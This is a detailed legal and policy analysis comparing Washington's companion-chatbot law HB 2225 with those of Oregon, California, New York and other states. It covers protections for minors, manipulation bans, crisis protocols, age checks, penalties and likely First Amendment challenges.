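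Covering minor-directed chatbots gives Washington a much smaller advantage over Oregon. A company that builds a chatbot for eight-year-olds has good reason to believe its users are minors, so Oregon's protections would normally apply to them. Oregon's law also covers a 15-year-old whose age the company has only estimated, while Washington's might not. Gluck considers Oregon's trigger the broadest of the three West Coast laws. Morgan Lewis also calls it broader than Washington's, although its comparison leaves out minor-directed chatbots.

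Washington's law is stronger in the range of products it covers. BakerHostetler missed this because it treated the four states' definitions as much the same. New York and Oregon have similar, narrower definitions, under which a system counts as a companion only if, among other things, it asks unprompted emotional questions. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant such as ChatGPT could plausibly argue that its product falls outside both laws, but would have a harder time arguing this in Washington.

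Oregon's exclusions are looser too. Oregon exempts any software that operates solely for education, although BakerHostetler wrote that only Washington exempts educational tools. Oregon doesn't share Washington's requirement that such software avoid open-ended companionship. It also exempts stand-alone voice assistants without Washington's conditions.

Oregon's law probably protects more of the minors who use a dedicated companion app. But Washington's law covers more kinds of chatbot, which could matter more for a teenager who confides in a general assistant.

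### Reminders

If an operator knows that a girl is a minor and she chats from 8:00 to 11:30 pm, Washington requires it to give her four notices. New York requires two, or only one if she has already had an opening notice that day, because operators there needn't repeat it. California and Oregon require the operator to tell her that she is talking to AI, but don't specify when. At 11:00, the operator must remind her of this and suggest a break.

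California's reminder may also be weaker because operators must provide it "by default", which suggests that a user may be able to switch it off. Washington's law has no such wording.

Washington requires the most notices, but it isn't clear that the extra ones protect anyone. A suggestion to take a break at least gives a teenager something to do, but nobody seems to have tested whether it works on companion apps. A teenager who never chats for three hours at a stretch may also never see it.

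### Sexual content

California's rule is the weakest of the three. A character could describe sex to a 14-year-old in detail without breaking the rule, as long as it sent no images and never directly told her to do anything sexual.

Oregon's law is closer to Washington's than its reputation suggests. Operators must take reasonable measures against statements that "simulate romantic interest or are sexual innuendo", and against role-play of romance between adults and minors. However, the law lists these as examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human. If a chatbot flirts with a minor while disclosing that it is software, its operator could argue that the rule doesn't apply. A court might reject that argument because it would leave the ban on innuendo with little effect. Washington's rule avoids the problem by banning suggestive dialogue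 with minors whether or not anyone is deceived, though critics called the term "suggestive" subjective.

### Manipulation

Washington's lead is clearest here. California's and New York's laws have no rules on manipulation, and Oregon's covers only part of Washington's list.

| Technique on Washington's list | Closest rule in Oregon |
|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support | None |
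| Excessive praise | Partial: "affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise use |
| Mimicking romance | Partial: simulated romantic interest, with the possible loophole described above |
| Simulating distress when the user wants to leave | Nearly the same, and covers other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy |
| Promoting isolation or exclusive reliance | None |
| Encouraging secrecy from parents | None |
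| Discouraging breaks | None, but the operator must suggest breaks |
| Soliciting spending to keep the relationship | None |

Five of the eight techniques on Washington's list, including encouraging secrecy and isolation, have no direct equivalent in Oregon's law. Washington's list is also open-ended, unlike Oregon's. Washington's rule might cover a chatbot that answers a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say, but Oregon's probably doesn't.

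Oregon's law covers some things that Washington's doesn't name. It restricts reward systems designed to maximise use, which might include those on the companion app Linky. It also restricts false statements about the chatbot's capabilities or training data, and claims that it is sentient. Washington requires measures against a chatbot claiming to be human, but a chatbot could say "I'm an AI, and I really do feel things" without clearly contradicting the required notice.

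Both laws also address emotional dependence, but Oregon's targets a chatbot that pretends to depend on the child, while Washington's targets one that encourages the child to depend on it. The Forum overlooked this when it described Oregon's as the only law with "broader behavioral restrictions" of this kind.

### Private lawsuits

BakerHostetler wrote that Washington's law "tops it all off with a private right of action". Axios reports that the Washington Liability Reform Coalition asked Ferguson to veto part of the bill, arguing that standards set through private lawsuits would create uncertainty for companies trying to comply, but he signed it unchanged.

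But a right to sue doesn't make Washington's law stronger than California's or Oregon's, because those laws also provide one, on terms better for plaintiffs. Washington requires an economic injury. In California, anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue, and in Oregon, a person can sue over a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact". That phrase normally covers more than financial loss, although a plaintiff must still show some real harm.

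In Washington, a family that spent $120 on subscriptions could recover at most $360 in damages. In Oregon, a family that proved an injury could recover at least $1,000 for a single violation. If a court counted ten missed reminders as ten violations, the total would be $10,000. Oregon courts might also count therapy costs as actual damages, and a family that used a free app could still have a claim.

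Neither California's law nor Oregon's defines a "violation". Baker Botts warned that if each message counted separately, one user's claim could reach tens of thousands of dollars and a class action tens of millions. It compared Oregon's law with Illinois's biometric privacy law, which led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. Companies have more reason to worry about liability on that scale than about a claim for the price of a subscription.

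The Forum's key takeaways wrongly list California and Washington as providing statutory damages, and the overview of Gluck's chart repeats the mistake. The detailed sections of both documents correctly name California and Oregon. Someone who read only the takeaways would not learn that Washington's law lacks statutory damages, which is one of its main weaknesses.

Washington's law allows stronger state enforcement because the attorney general can seek civil penalties for any violation. The California and Oregon laws provide only for private lawsuits, though officials there can use general consumer protection laws. In New York, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

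### Help for a suicidal teenager

BakerHostetler's comparison mentioned that Oregon's crisis protocol requires more than Washington's, but this didn't change its conclusion. This may be the most important difference between the two laws for a teenager in danger.

Oregon requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts, and California requires them for measuring those thoughts, while Washington requires only "reasonable methods". Washington also has no rule for what the chatbot does if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the first referral, whereas Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide this.

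The Oregon rule has its own weakness, because the legislature didn't define "additional intervention", which could mean repeating the phone number or bringing in a person. The Forum contrasts the rule with an unsuccessful Virginia bill that would have required reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases. That requirement raised concerns about privacy and safety. Oregon's rule does at least require companies to plan for users who dismiss the first message and keep talking.

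Oregon also requires the referral to include contact details and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. If the operator identifies a user as under 25, the chatbot may instead refer them to a "youthline", an accredited service through which young people support their peers. Oregon doesn't require companies to mention youthlines, and an operator in Washington could also offer one alongside a suicide hotline or crisis text line.

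All three West Coast laws require measures against content that encourages self-harm, but Washington's goes further on eating disorders. The commentators disagreed about which states have the self-harm requirement. BakerHostetler credited only Oregon and Washington with it, and the Forum credited only California and Washington.

California goes furthest on reporting to the state. From 1 July 2027, operators must report their number of crisis referrals and their protocols each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish data from the reports. Oregon's operators must post an annual report online by 31 December. Gluck says Washington has no comparable requirement, but operators there must publish their number of crisis referrals on their websites and in their apps. Washington has no office that collects these figures in one place, where a researcher could compare companies.

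California also requires operators to warn users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". No other law in the comparison requires this, but a general warning will probably do little to protect a child who has already downloaded the app.

### Is the law modelled on an industry-friendly one?

In September 2026, however, NPR reported that chatbot bills in Washington, Oregon, Hawaii and Iowa were "largely modeled" on California's SB 243, which consumer advocates consider industry-friendly.

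The advocates' complaint dates from 2025, when California's legislature narrowed SB 243 before passing it. According to Governing's *California Lawmakers Aim to Protect Kids From AI Chatbots*, the bill lost the support of a national paediatricians' association and some online safety groups. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said lawmakers had made "industry-led changes" and ignored her group's edits. She objected that the bill exempted too many chatbots, including those in video games, and no longer required independent checks of companies' compliance.

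Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored SB 243, replied that many of the changes were compromises needed to pass it, and that California otherwise had no protections. The trade group CCIA thought the changes had improved the bill but still opposed it. CCIA reportedly preferred SB 243 to a rival bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, so "industry-friendly" seems to mean friendlier than that bill.

Washington borrowed heavily from SB 243. The two laws use nearly the same wording to define a companion chatbot, to exclude video games and speakers, and to require a statement that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human." Some of Haworth's criticisms therefore also apply to HB 2225, which excludes video games and has no independent checks.

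The borrowed definition made Washington's law broader because it replaced the original bill's test based on unprompted emotional questions. The rules on manipulation, suggestive dialogue and minor-directed chatbots don't come from SB 243. NPR's description fits the framework of Washington's law much better than it fits section 4, which contains most of the protections for minors.

Advocates have criticized bills in other states more seriously. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes six bills from early 2026 that resembled Oregon's but limited lawsuits and defined more narrowly when companies must protect minors. Five of them also exempted chatbots within another service, which could have excluded popular products from companies such as Google and Meta. Washington's HB 2225 was not among the six. It has no exemption for chatbots within another service, and it lets individuals sue.

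The LEAD for Kids Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, is a better measure of what advocates wanted. It would have required companies to stop chatbots from encouraging minors to use drugs, commit violence or break the law. It would also have barred them from offering children mental health therapy without a professional's supervision, and from telling children what they wanted to hear at the expense of the facts or their safety. HB 2225 contains none of those rules, so it could be the strongest law in BakerHostetler's comparison and still fall well short of what advocates asked for.

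### What "strongest" measured

BakerHostetler, a law firm whose clients need to know how much work a law will create, compared what four statutes required of companies. Washington's demands the most changes to how a chatbot talks to a minor. For example, if a company knows that a girl is 14 and its character urges her to hide their relationship from her mother, Washington's law gives her the clearest protection of the four.

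The claim doesn't hold for every child. If the app counts as a companion under Oregon's law, that law better protects a 15-year-old who has given a false birth date but whom the company's software flags as a suspected minor. It also better protects a boy who keeps talking about suicide after the chatbot has given him a phone number. Parents who want compensation for harm to their child would be better served by the right to sue under California's or Oregon's law.

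"Strongest of the four" was therefore a fair description of Washington's rules on chatbot behaviour, but not of the law as a whole. On 29 May, less than two months after BakerHostetler's article, the advocacy group Healthier Colorado made a competing claim, announcing that its state now had "the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law in the Country". The Colorado bill was one of the six that had worried critics in March.

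## How do the later laws of other states compare?

HB 2225's protections for minors will no longer be the strongest of any state's by the time the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York each enacted a second, stricter chatbot law in September and October 2026, and New York's takes effect on the same day as Washington's.

Tobey and colleagues list twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of September: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The two newer laws, from California and New York, don't change that number because both states were already on the list. New York's appears to be the latest as of early December. More laws are likely, since legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills this year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*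 (2026).

### New claims to be the strongest

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. His office announced that he had signed the nation's strongest child safety laws on chatbots and social media. On 28 October, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B, and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who carried it in the Assembly, said New York now had "the strongest law in the country" protecting children from predatory algorithms. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports Bores's remark and links to Newsom's announcement. (The article gives California's bill the number SB 3001, which is the number of Hawaii's.)

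Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, also called New York's law the strongest in the country (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids as states*). But his organisation had helped develop the bill, as a New York State Senate press release shows. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that California's and New York's laws were the most comprehensive to date. Her opinion is more useful because she had no part in either law that she was promoting.

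### Finding out who is a minor

Washington doesn't require companies to find out how old their users are, but four other states now do in some form. The difference matters most for a 15-year-old who enters a false adult birth date and gives no other clue to her age, because Washington's rules for minors usually won't protect her.

| State | What the operator must do about age | Is she protected as a minor? |
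|---|---|---|
| California | Determine each user's age, or protect everyone | Yes, unless an age signal or check wrongly shows an adult |
| New York | Use a reasonable age check before offering "unsafe" features to anyone | Yes, unless the check mistakes her for an adult |
| Colorado | Estimate each user's age by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods | Yes, if the estimate is right and counts as "knowing" |
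| Georgia | Estimate age where this is proportionate to the risk of access to sexual features | Depends on the app and the estimate |

New York's statute, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lets an operator rely on what users say about their age only if they say they are minors, so a typed birth date won't be enough to show that a user is an adult. Under California's system, a parent's old phone may send an adult age signal even when a child is using it. For chatbots on the web, Eichen and Leong expect the standard to come from rules that California's attorney general proposed in May for social media. Those rules would accept face scans or government ID but not a user's own statement of age.

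In California, companies can avoid determining ages by treating all users as children. Few companion apps are likely to choose this, because adults would then get the children's time limits, and the company couldn't lift the limits for a user without actual knowledge that the user was an adult. A company can also exclude minors. It then has to determine ages and publish how it does so, but most of the other duties don't apply.

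Colorado's act still ties its rules for minors to what the operator "knows", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Unlike Washington, Colorado has an official who can clarify the details. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August, although the act made rules on chatbots optional, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Eichen and Leong think largely the same methods of estimating age will satisfy both Colorado and California law.

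These age checks reduce users' privacy. New York's law limits the loss by requiring operators to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

### Time limits, memory and audits

HB 2225 mostly regulates what a chatbot says. Adam's Law also regulates how long a child can use it and what it remembers. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires four default settings for children from 1 July 2027, which only a parent can change:

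- no memory of earlier conversations, with looser rules for 16- and 17-year-olds
- no push notifications
- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day on the company's companion chatbots.

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. Parents can also block access completely for a child under 16.

For the girl in the earlier example, who chats from 8:00 to 11:30 pm, Washington requires four notices that the chatbot isn't human, and she can ignore all of them. In California, the app must end her session at 9:00. She could come back for a second hour, and the statute doesn't define how long she would have to stay away first. She could also switch to another company's app, since the daily limit applies to each operator separately.

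These limits may help with teenagers' attachment to chatbots that use no manipulative techniques, a problem HB 2225 barely addresses. No one knows whether the limits reduce attachment or only annoy teenagers.

Adam's Law also requires an operator, before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, to assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, as well as intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must name the public benchmarks it consulted and, if it used no other tests, explain why. It must then take and document measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. A Washington company could do the same to show that its measures were reasonable, but HB 2225 does not require it to.

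An independent auditor must check whether the company has complied, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029, with another every two years. The company has to publish only a high-level summary.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The exemption covers most dedicated companion apps, which did worst in tests of how chatbots respond to teenagers in crisis. Character.AI, whose app and business sold for $24.7 million in December's auction, would almost certainly be exempt unless its buyer is much larger.

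California's legislature also weakened its bill before passing it. Successive summaries on CalMatters' bill tracker show that earlier drafts would have given companies a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risks and let families seek punitive damages, but the final law does neither. The legislature dropped an annual public report by the attorney general on the audits as well, although GovBuddy's summary of the law still includes it.

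### What a chatbot may not say to a minor

Washington's list of eight manipulative techniques was its clearest advantage over the earlier laws. California and New York now cover most of the same techniques.

| Technique on Washington's list | Adam's Law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support | Covered, as encouraging emotional reliance or frequent returns | Partly, as an emotional appeal |
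| Excessive praise | Covered, with no need to show what it was designed to do | Covered, as flattery or sycophancy |
| Mimicking romance | Covered | Covered, as is any claim to a personal relationship |
| Simulating distress when the user wants to leave | Partly, as a claim to have emotions | Covered, as human emotion or an emotional appeal |
| Promoting isolation or exclusive reliance | Partly | Isolation covered |
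| Encouraging secrecy from parents | Covered if the chatbot encourages the child to conceal use | Covered if the secret is about the chatbot |
| Discouraging breaks | Covered | No direct rule |
| Soliciting spending to keep the relationship | Covered | No direct rule |

Both states also forbid things that HB 2225 doesn't mention. In California, operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, trying to diagnose or treat a child, or encouraging drinking or drug use. Operators also may not sell a child's personal information or use what the child says in a chat to target advertising. HB 2225 has no rules on what companies do with children's conversations.

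New York's list of twelve "unsafe" features is broader still. A chatbot may not tell a minor its "personal opinions", imply that it has a professional relationship with the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It also may not suggest that it is a human character, even a fictional one, so it can't play a human boyfriend.

New York's law also has a stricter standard than Washington's, because a company that provides an unsafe feature to a minor breaks the law even if it took reasonable measures to prevent this. Connecticut's law is also strict. It bans offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably *capable* of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Tobey and colleagues found this list of interactions broader than other states'. Even the best models in recent benchmarks sometimes encouraged a child's dependence,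 so under a strict reading, companies might be able to safely offer few open-ended chatbots to teenagers in Connecticut.

Colorado's rules are more modest. Operators must take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence, and they may not reward minors with points for using the chatbot more. The state Senate toughened the bill by requiring chatbots to shut down sexual conversations. According to the Miami Herald, the senator behind that amendment cited the death of Juliana Peralta, whose mother, Cynthia Montoya, nevertheless opposed the bill.

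Broad bans can also prohibit harmless conversations. Gluck told LaCasse that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells a boy his essay is brilliant may be flattering him, and one that calls itself his maths tutor may be implying a professional relationship. The law also has no exclusion for video games. Read literally, it would stop a studio from letting minors talk to an innkeeper character built on a language model, even if he talks only about the price of ale, because he is a fictional human.

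The rule on memory could be more harmful. It bars chatbots in New York from using information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session. This would stop a companion from using old confidences to build intimacy. But taken literally, it would also stop ChatGPT from using OpenAI's "safety summaries", which carry a warning from one conversation into the next. If a girl says on Monday that she wants to die and on Tuesday asks how many pills are in a packet, the chatbot should take into account what she said on Monday. California's legislature avoided this problem by excluding information needed for the child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can make rules under the law and may have to address the problem in those rules.

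### When a teenager is in immediate danger

All twelve states require a crisis protocol that refers users to help. In Washington, the operator's duty to respond ends with the referral. Tobey and colleagues found that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require protocols to cover what happens when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

California will go further for children from July. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

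1. Notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, and tell the child that it is doing so. This option isn't available if notifying the parent would risk serious harm to the child.
2. Give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

The choice is sensible because little is known about which option works better. A direct connection, or "warm handoff", suits teenagers who don't want a parent to find out. The weakness is that an operator can always choose the handoff, even when a parent is linked and would want to know. The operator must notify a parent, if practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must then keep the records for at least three years, which could help a family that wants to sue.

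The duty also depends on the operator determining that a threat exists. A company whose software misses the signs has nothing to act on.

Colorado's law may produce the most useful information. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) explains that, from 1 July 2027, operators must send the state an annual report on their crisis protocols, and the state must publish the reports. In Washington, operators publish their referral counts on their own sites and apps.

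### Penalties and lawsuits

Suppose that a company breaks one rule once for each of 1,000 children. The maximum penalties differ a good deal.

| | Washington | California (Adam's Law) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for minors begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027; age checks from 1 January | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $7,500 per violation, and possibly $5,000 more | $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
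| Total for 1,000 children | $7.5 million to $12.5 million | $5 million or $15 million | $25 million |
| Can families sue? | Yes, for economic losses | Yes, for actual harm | No |

The New York attorney general can also ask a court to make a company give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. But families can't sue under the law. An earlier draft would have let them seek punitive damages, which the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticized as an "unquantifiable litigation risk".

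California's Adam's Law is much better than Washington's law for a family whose child has been hurt. If a daughter needs $6,000 of therapy because a company broke the main rules on children's safety, her parents can sue for that money, even if the app was free. They can also sue over serious emotional distress. In Washington, they could recover at most three times the price of a subscription. But Washington's law is more useful for small losses, because Adam's Law requires a financial loss of more than $1,000. A California family that lost only $120 on a subscription couldn't sue under it.

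### Carve-outs in other states

Some of the other nine states' laws are weaker than they look because they leave out many of the chatbots that teenagers use. In March, Transformer examined bills from six states, all of which except Arizona now have chatbot laws. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. That exemption would help a company that puts its chatbot inside a social network or a search engine, but not a start-up with a stand-alone app.

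The bills also narrowed the definition of a known minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's covered only minors with an account, so a child who used a chatbot without signing in would have had no extra protection. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called such wording a "technical loophole". Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that legislators would think they had "fixed the problem" when they had not.

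Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. A trade group that Google belongs to told Transformer that the company had been consistent about what it wanted, but that the group had not seen a model bill. Legislators amended some of the bills after March, so the drafts aren't a reliable guide to every final law. Still, NPR found in September that some of the laws enacted this year exempt most of the popular chatbots.

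Colorado's act covers general-purpose assistants, according to Seyfarth. It exempts services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", an exemption the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked the state to clarify. Washington's exclusions have conditions that make them harder to exploit. New York's new law is at least as broad as Washington's, because it covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, even if the system can't sustain a relationship. It exempts a customer service or research bot only if the bot can't respond on other topics.

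### Where Washington still leads

Washington gives more protection than most states to people whom a company treats as adults. Tobey and colleagues found that its law "goes furthest" on honesty about being a machine, because operators must try to stop chatbots from telling any user that they are human, while several other states have that rule only for minors. Washington's rule also helps teenagers whom an age check has mistaken for adults, a mistake that will keep happening under the California and New York laws.

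HB 2225 requires a crisis protocol that looks for eating disorders in users of all ages. California's new law requires measures to stop chatbots from encouraging disordered eating in children, which HB 2225 may not require. But the California law doesn't require operators to detect eating disorders in children and refer them to help.

For the first six months of 2027, Washington will also have stronger protections for minors than California on sexual content and manipulation. Adam's Law deletes California's existing rules for known minors on 1 January, but the rules that replace them don't begin until 1 July. Read literally, California's two companion chatbot laws will require companies to determine which users are children during those months, but will impose almost no duties specific to those children. BakerHostetler's April comparison of the two states' protections for minors used the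 California rules that will end on the day Washington's begin.

Washington's open-ended list may prove to be its most lasting advantage, because it may cover tricks that no legislature thought to name, such as a chatbot hinting that it has one more thing to say when the user says goodbye. California's list is closed, so it would cover that hint only if a court treated it as discouraging a break. New York's doesn't clearly cover it unless the attorney general adds it by rule.

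## Could the courts or Congress stop the law?

Nobody appears to have challenged HB 2225, or any other state's companion chatbot law, in court as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that such laws would survive a challenge. The earliest laws, in California and New York, require little of companies, and a company accused of contributing to a teenager's death may not want to argue publicly for the right to have its chatbot beg a child not to leave a conversation. Section 4 of HB 2225 requires more, and no company has had to comply with it yet.

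The closest case is xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block the ban, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The judge also faulted xAI for waiting almost three months to sue, reasoning that Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised. A company that sued over HB 2225 now would have waited more than eight months since the signing, though it could reply that the law isn't yet in force. The Minnesota case is also easier for a state to win, because a fake nude image harms the person in the picture, while a companion chatbot's words go to a user who chose to talk to it.

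### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. The best-known ruling comes from Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's death. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she let the company rely on its users' right to *receive* speech, which could lead to much the same protection.

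Her ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind judges in Washington. If the settlement in the case holds, no appeals court will review it.

A company that says its chatbot's replies are its own expression will struggle to also argue that nobody there chose the words. The state has to show design, because several items in section 4 cover only output "designed to" have some effect on a child. But the more evidence it finds that a company designed its characters to be clingy, the more the clinginess looks like a creative choice, which helps the company argue that it is protected speech. A judge may well assume that the output is protected and move on to how strict the test should be, since the Supreme Court has already held that the First Amendment protects video games, which also respond to what the user does.

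### How strict is the test?

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech based on its content. Under this test, which few laws survive, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

The most worrying precedent for Washington is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority held that a state can't create a new category of speech forbidden only to children. It found that California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, and objected that the law ignored violence in other media, such as cartoons.

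A company could make each of these points about HB 2225. The legislature cited no studies, the best experiments on manipulative goodbyes involved adults, and the law doesn't restrict flattery in romance novels that 15-year-olds read. Washington can point to a more serious harm than California could, teenage suicide, but the evidence that chatbots caused these deaths still consists largely of allegations that no jury has decided.

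*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is more helpful to Washington. By 6–3, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test for states to pass, because states may keep such material from children and the burden on adults was incidental. Mike Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, had warned that this reasoning would spread beyond pornography. He thinks it has, citing a June 2026 decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in favor of Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media.

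Other judges have been less receptive. In February 2026, one blocked a Virginia law limiting children's access to social media, as Bissell describes in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*.

The rulings of the Ninth Circuit matter most, because they bind federal judges in Washington. Two of them came in suits by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies:

- In 2024, the court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful content.
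- In 2025, it refused to block most of a California law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for minors, partly because NetChoice hadn't shown how the law would affect each platform's feed. But it did block a rule that hid the number of "likes" on posts from minors, because that rule singled out particular content.

Rules about how a service works therefore seem to fare better in court than rules about which messages it may show, although the "likes" ruling shows that a design rule can easily turn out to be a rule about content.

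### When the state requires a notice

Courts are more lenient when the government makes a business disclose facts about its own product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the information must be factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

States have had difficulty defending social media warning laws under this test. A federal judge blocked Colorado's in November 2025, according to The Center Square's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025). Paul Taske of NetChoice said the government may not force companies to adopt its position on "important and controversial topics". NetChoice is now making similar arguments against warning laws in New York (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*) and California. It says California's law would force services to "act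 as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

HB 2225's notice is much easier to defend because nobody disputes that a chatbot is not human, while scientists disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. A company would do better to challenge the hourly schedule. It could cite the researchers who fear that reminders make isolated users feel lonelier, and argue that repeating the notice every hour is a burden without a proven benefit. That might persuade a judge to scrutinize the hourly rule more closely, but probably not to strike down the notice at the start.

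### The rules, ranked by exposure

This ranking assumes that a court treats chatbot output as protected speech. If it doesn't, most of these objections fall away.

| Rule | Who it protects | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative techniques | Minors | High |
| Suggestive dialogue | Minors | High |
| Content encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm | Everyone | Fairly high |
| Sexually explicit content | Minors | Fairly low |
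| Crisis referrals and the published count | Everyone | Low |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Everyone | Lowest |

**Manipulation.** Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, because whether a reply breaks this rule depends on what it says and how warmly. Some of the rule's eight examples are easier to defend than others. Asking a child to spend money is commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely, and telling her she will otherwise lose her companion may also be misleading. The ban on telling her to hide the relationship from her parents has a clear purpose and restricts little other speech. The limits on praise and romance are harder to defend, because both are common in books and films that teenagers may lawfully buy. The rule's open-ended wording helps it cover new tactics, but is a weakness in court because judges demand more clarity from laws that restrict speech.

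**Sexual content.** Since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court has let states keep sexual material from minors only if it is obscene by the standards for minors. Much of what a chatbot might write in an explicit scene would qualify, but a frank answer about contraception wouldn't. A court could save the ban on "sexually explicit content" by reading it to cover only material that is obscene for minors. It would have more trouble saving the ban on "suggestive dialogue", since flirting isn't obscene even for a 14-year-old.

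**Self-harm.** The ban on harmful content is more open to legal challenge than the rest of the crisis protocol because it also covers adults, including a novelist who wants details for a scene. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which involved a man who urged strangers online to kill themselves, Minnesota's highest court held that the state could not make it a crime to encourage or advise suicide. The state could still punish assisting a suicide, which might include telling a particular person how to do it. By that reasoning, Washington's ban on "encouraging" self-harm is more vulnerable than its ban on instructions, at least when the person asking is in danger. The Minnesota decision doesn't bind Washington courts, and it concerned a criminal law, while HB 2225 carries only civil penalties.

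The crisis referral gives users a phone number, which is hard to call controversial. The duty to publish the protocol carries slightly more legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. HB 2225 requires companies to publish only a description of their safeguards and the number of crisis referrals, not their opinions on such categories.

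### How Washington could defend the law

The state's main defence would be that section 4 regulates product design and business conduct. A notification that pulls a child back to an app, or a script that runs whenever a user says goodbye, affects the user much as a slot machine does. The legislature also placed the law under the Consumer Protection Act, which has long barred deceptive sales tactics.

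The argument that such a law regulates design rather than speech has failed at least once. Arkansas banned social media platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know can have harmful effects, and in December 2025 a federal judge blocked the law. He found that it "prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its plainly legitimate sweep" (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). Arkansas was trying to prevent harms much like those behind HB 2225, including suicide and eating disorders. A company can obey the rules on most of HB 2225's eight techniques only by changing what its chatbot says, so calling them design rules won't be enough.

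A second defence of the law is that when a chatbot says it is lonely, it is making a false statement to keep a customer. States can punish deception in commerce, and this argument covers simulated distress and pressure to spend fairly well, but it is weak for praise, because "that was a brilliant essay" is an opinion. Companies would also argue that a character's loneliness is fiction, and that the user has just read a notice saying so.

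Washington can also show that the rules in section 4 don't apply to adults on general-audience apps, and that the law doesn't require anyone to prove their age. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent rules for social media because they probably violated the rights of both users and companies (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). HB 2225 has no such rules. Its knowledge standard leaves out the 15-year-old who enters a false birth date, but it makes the law easier to defend in court.

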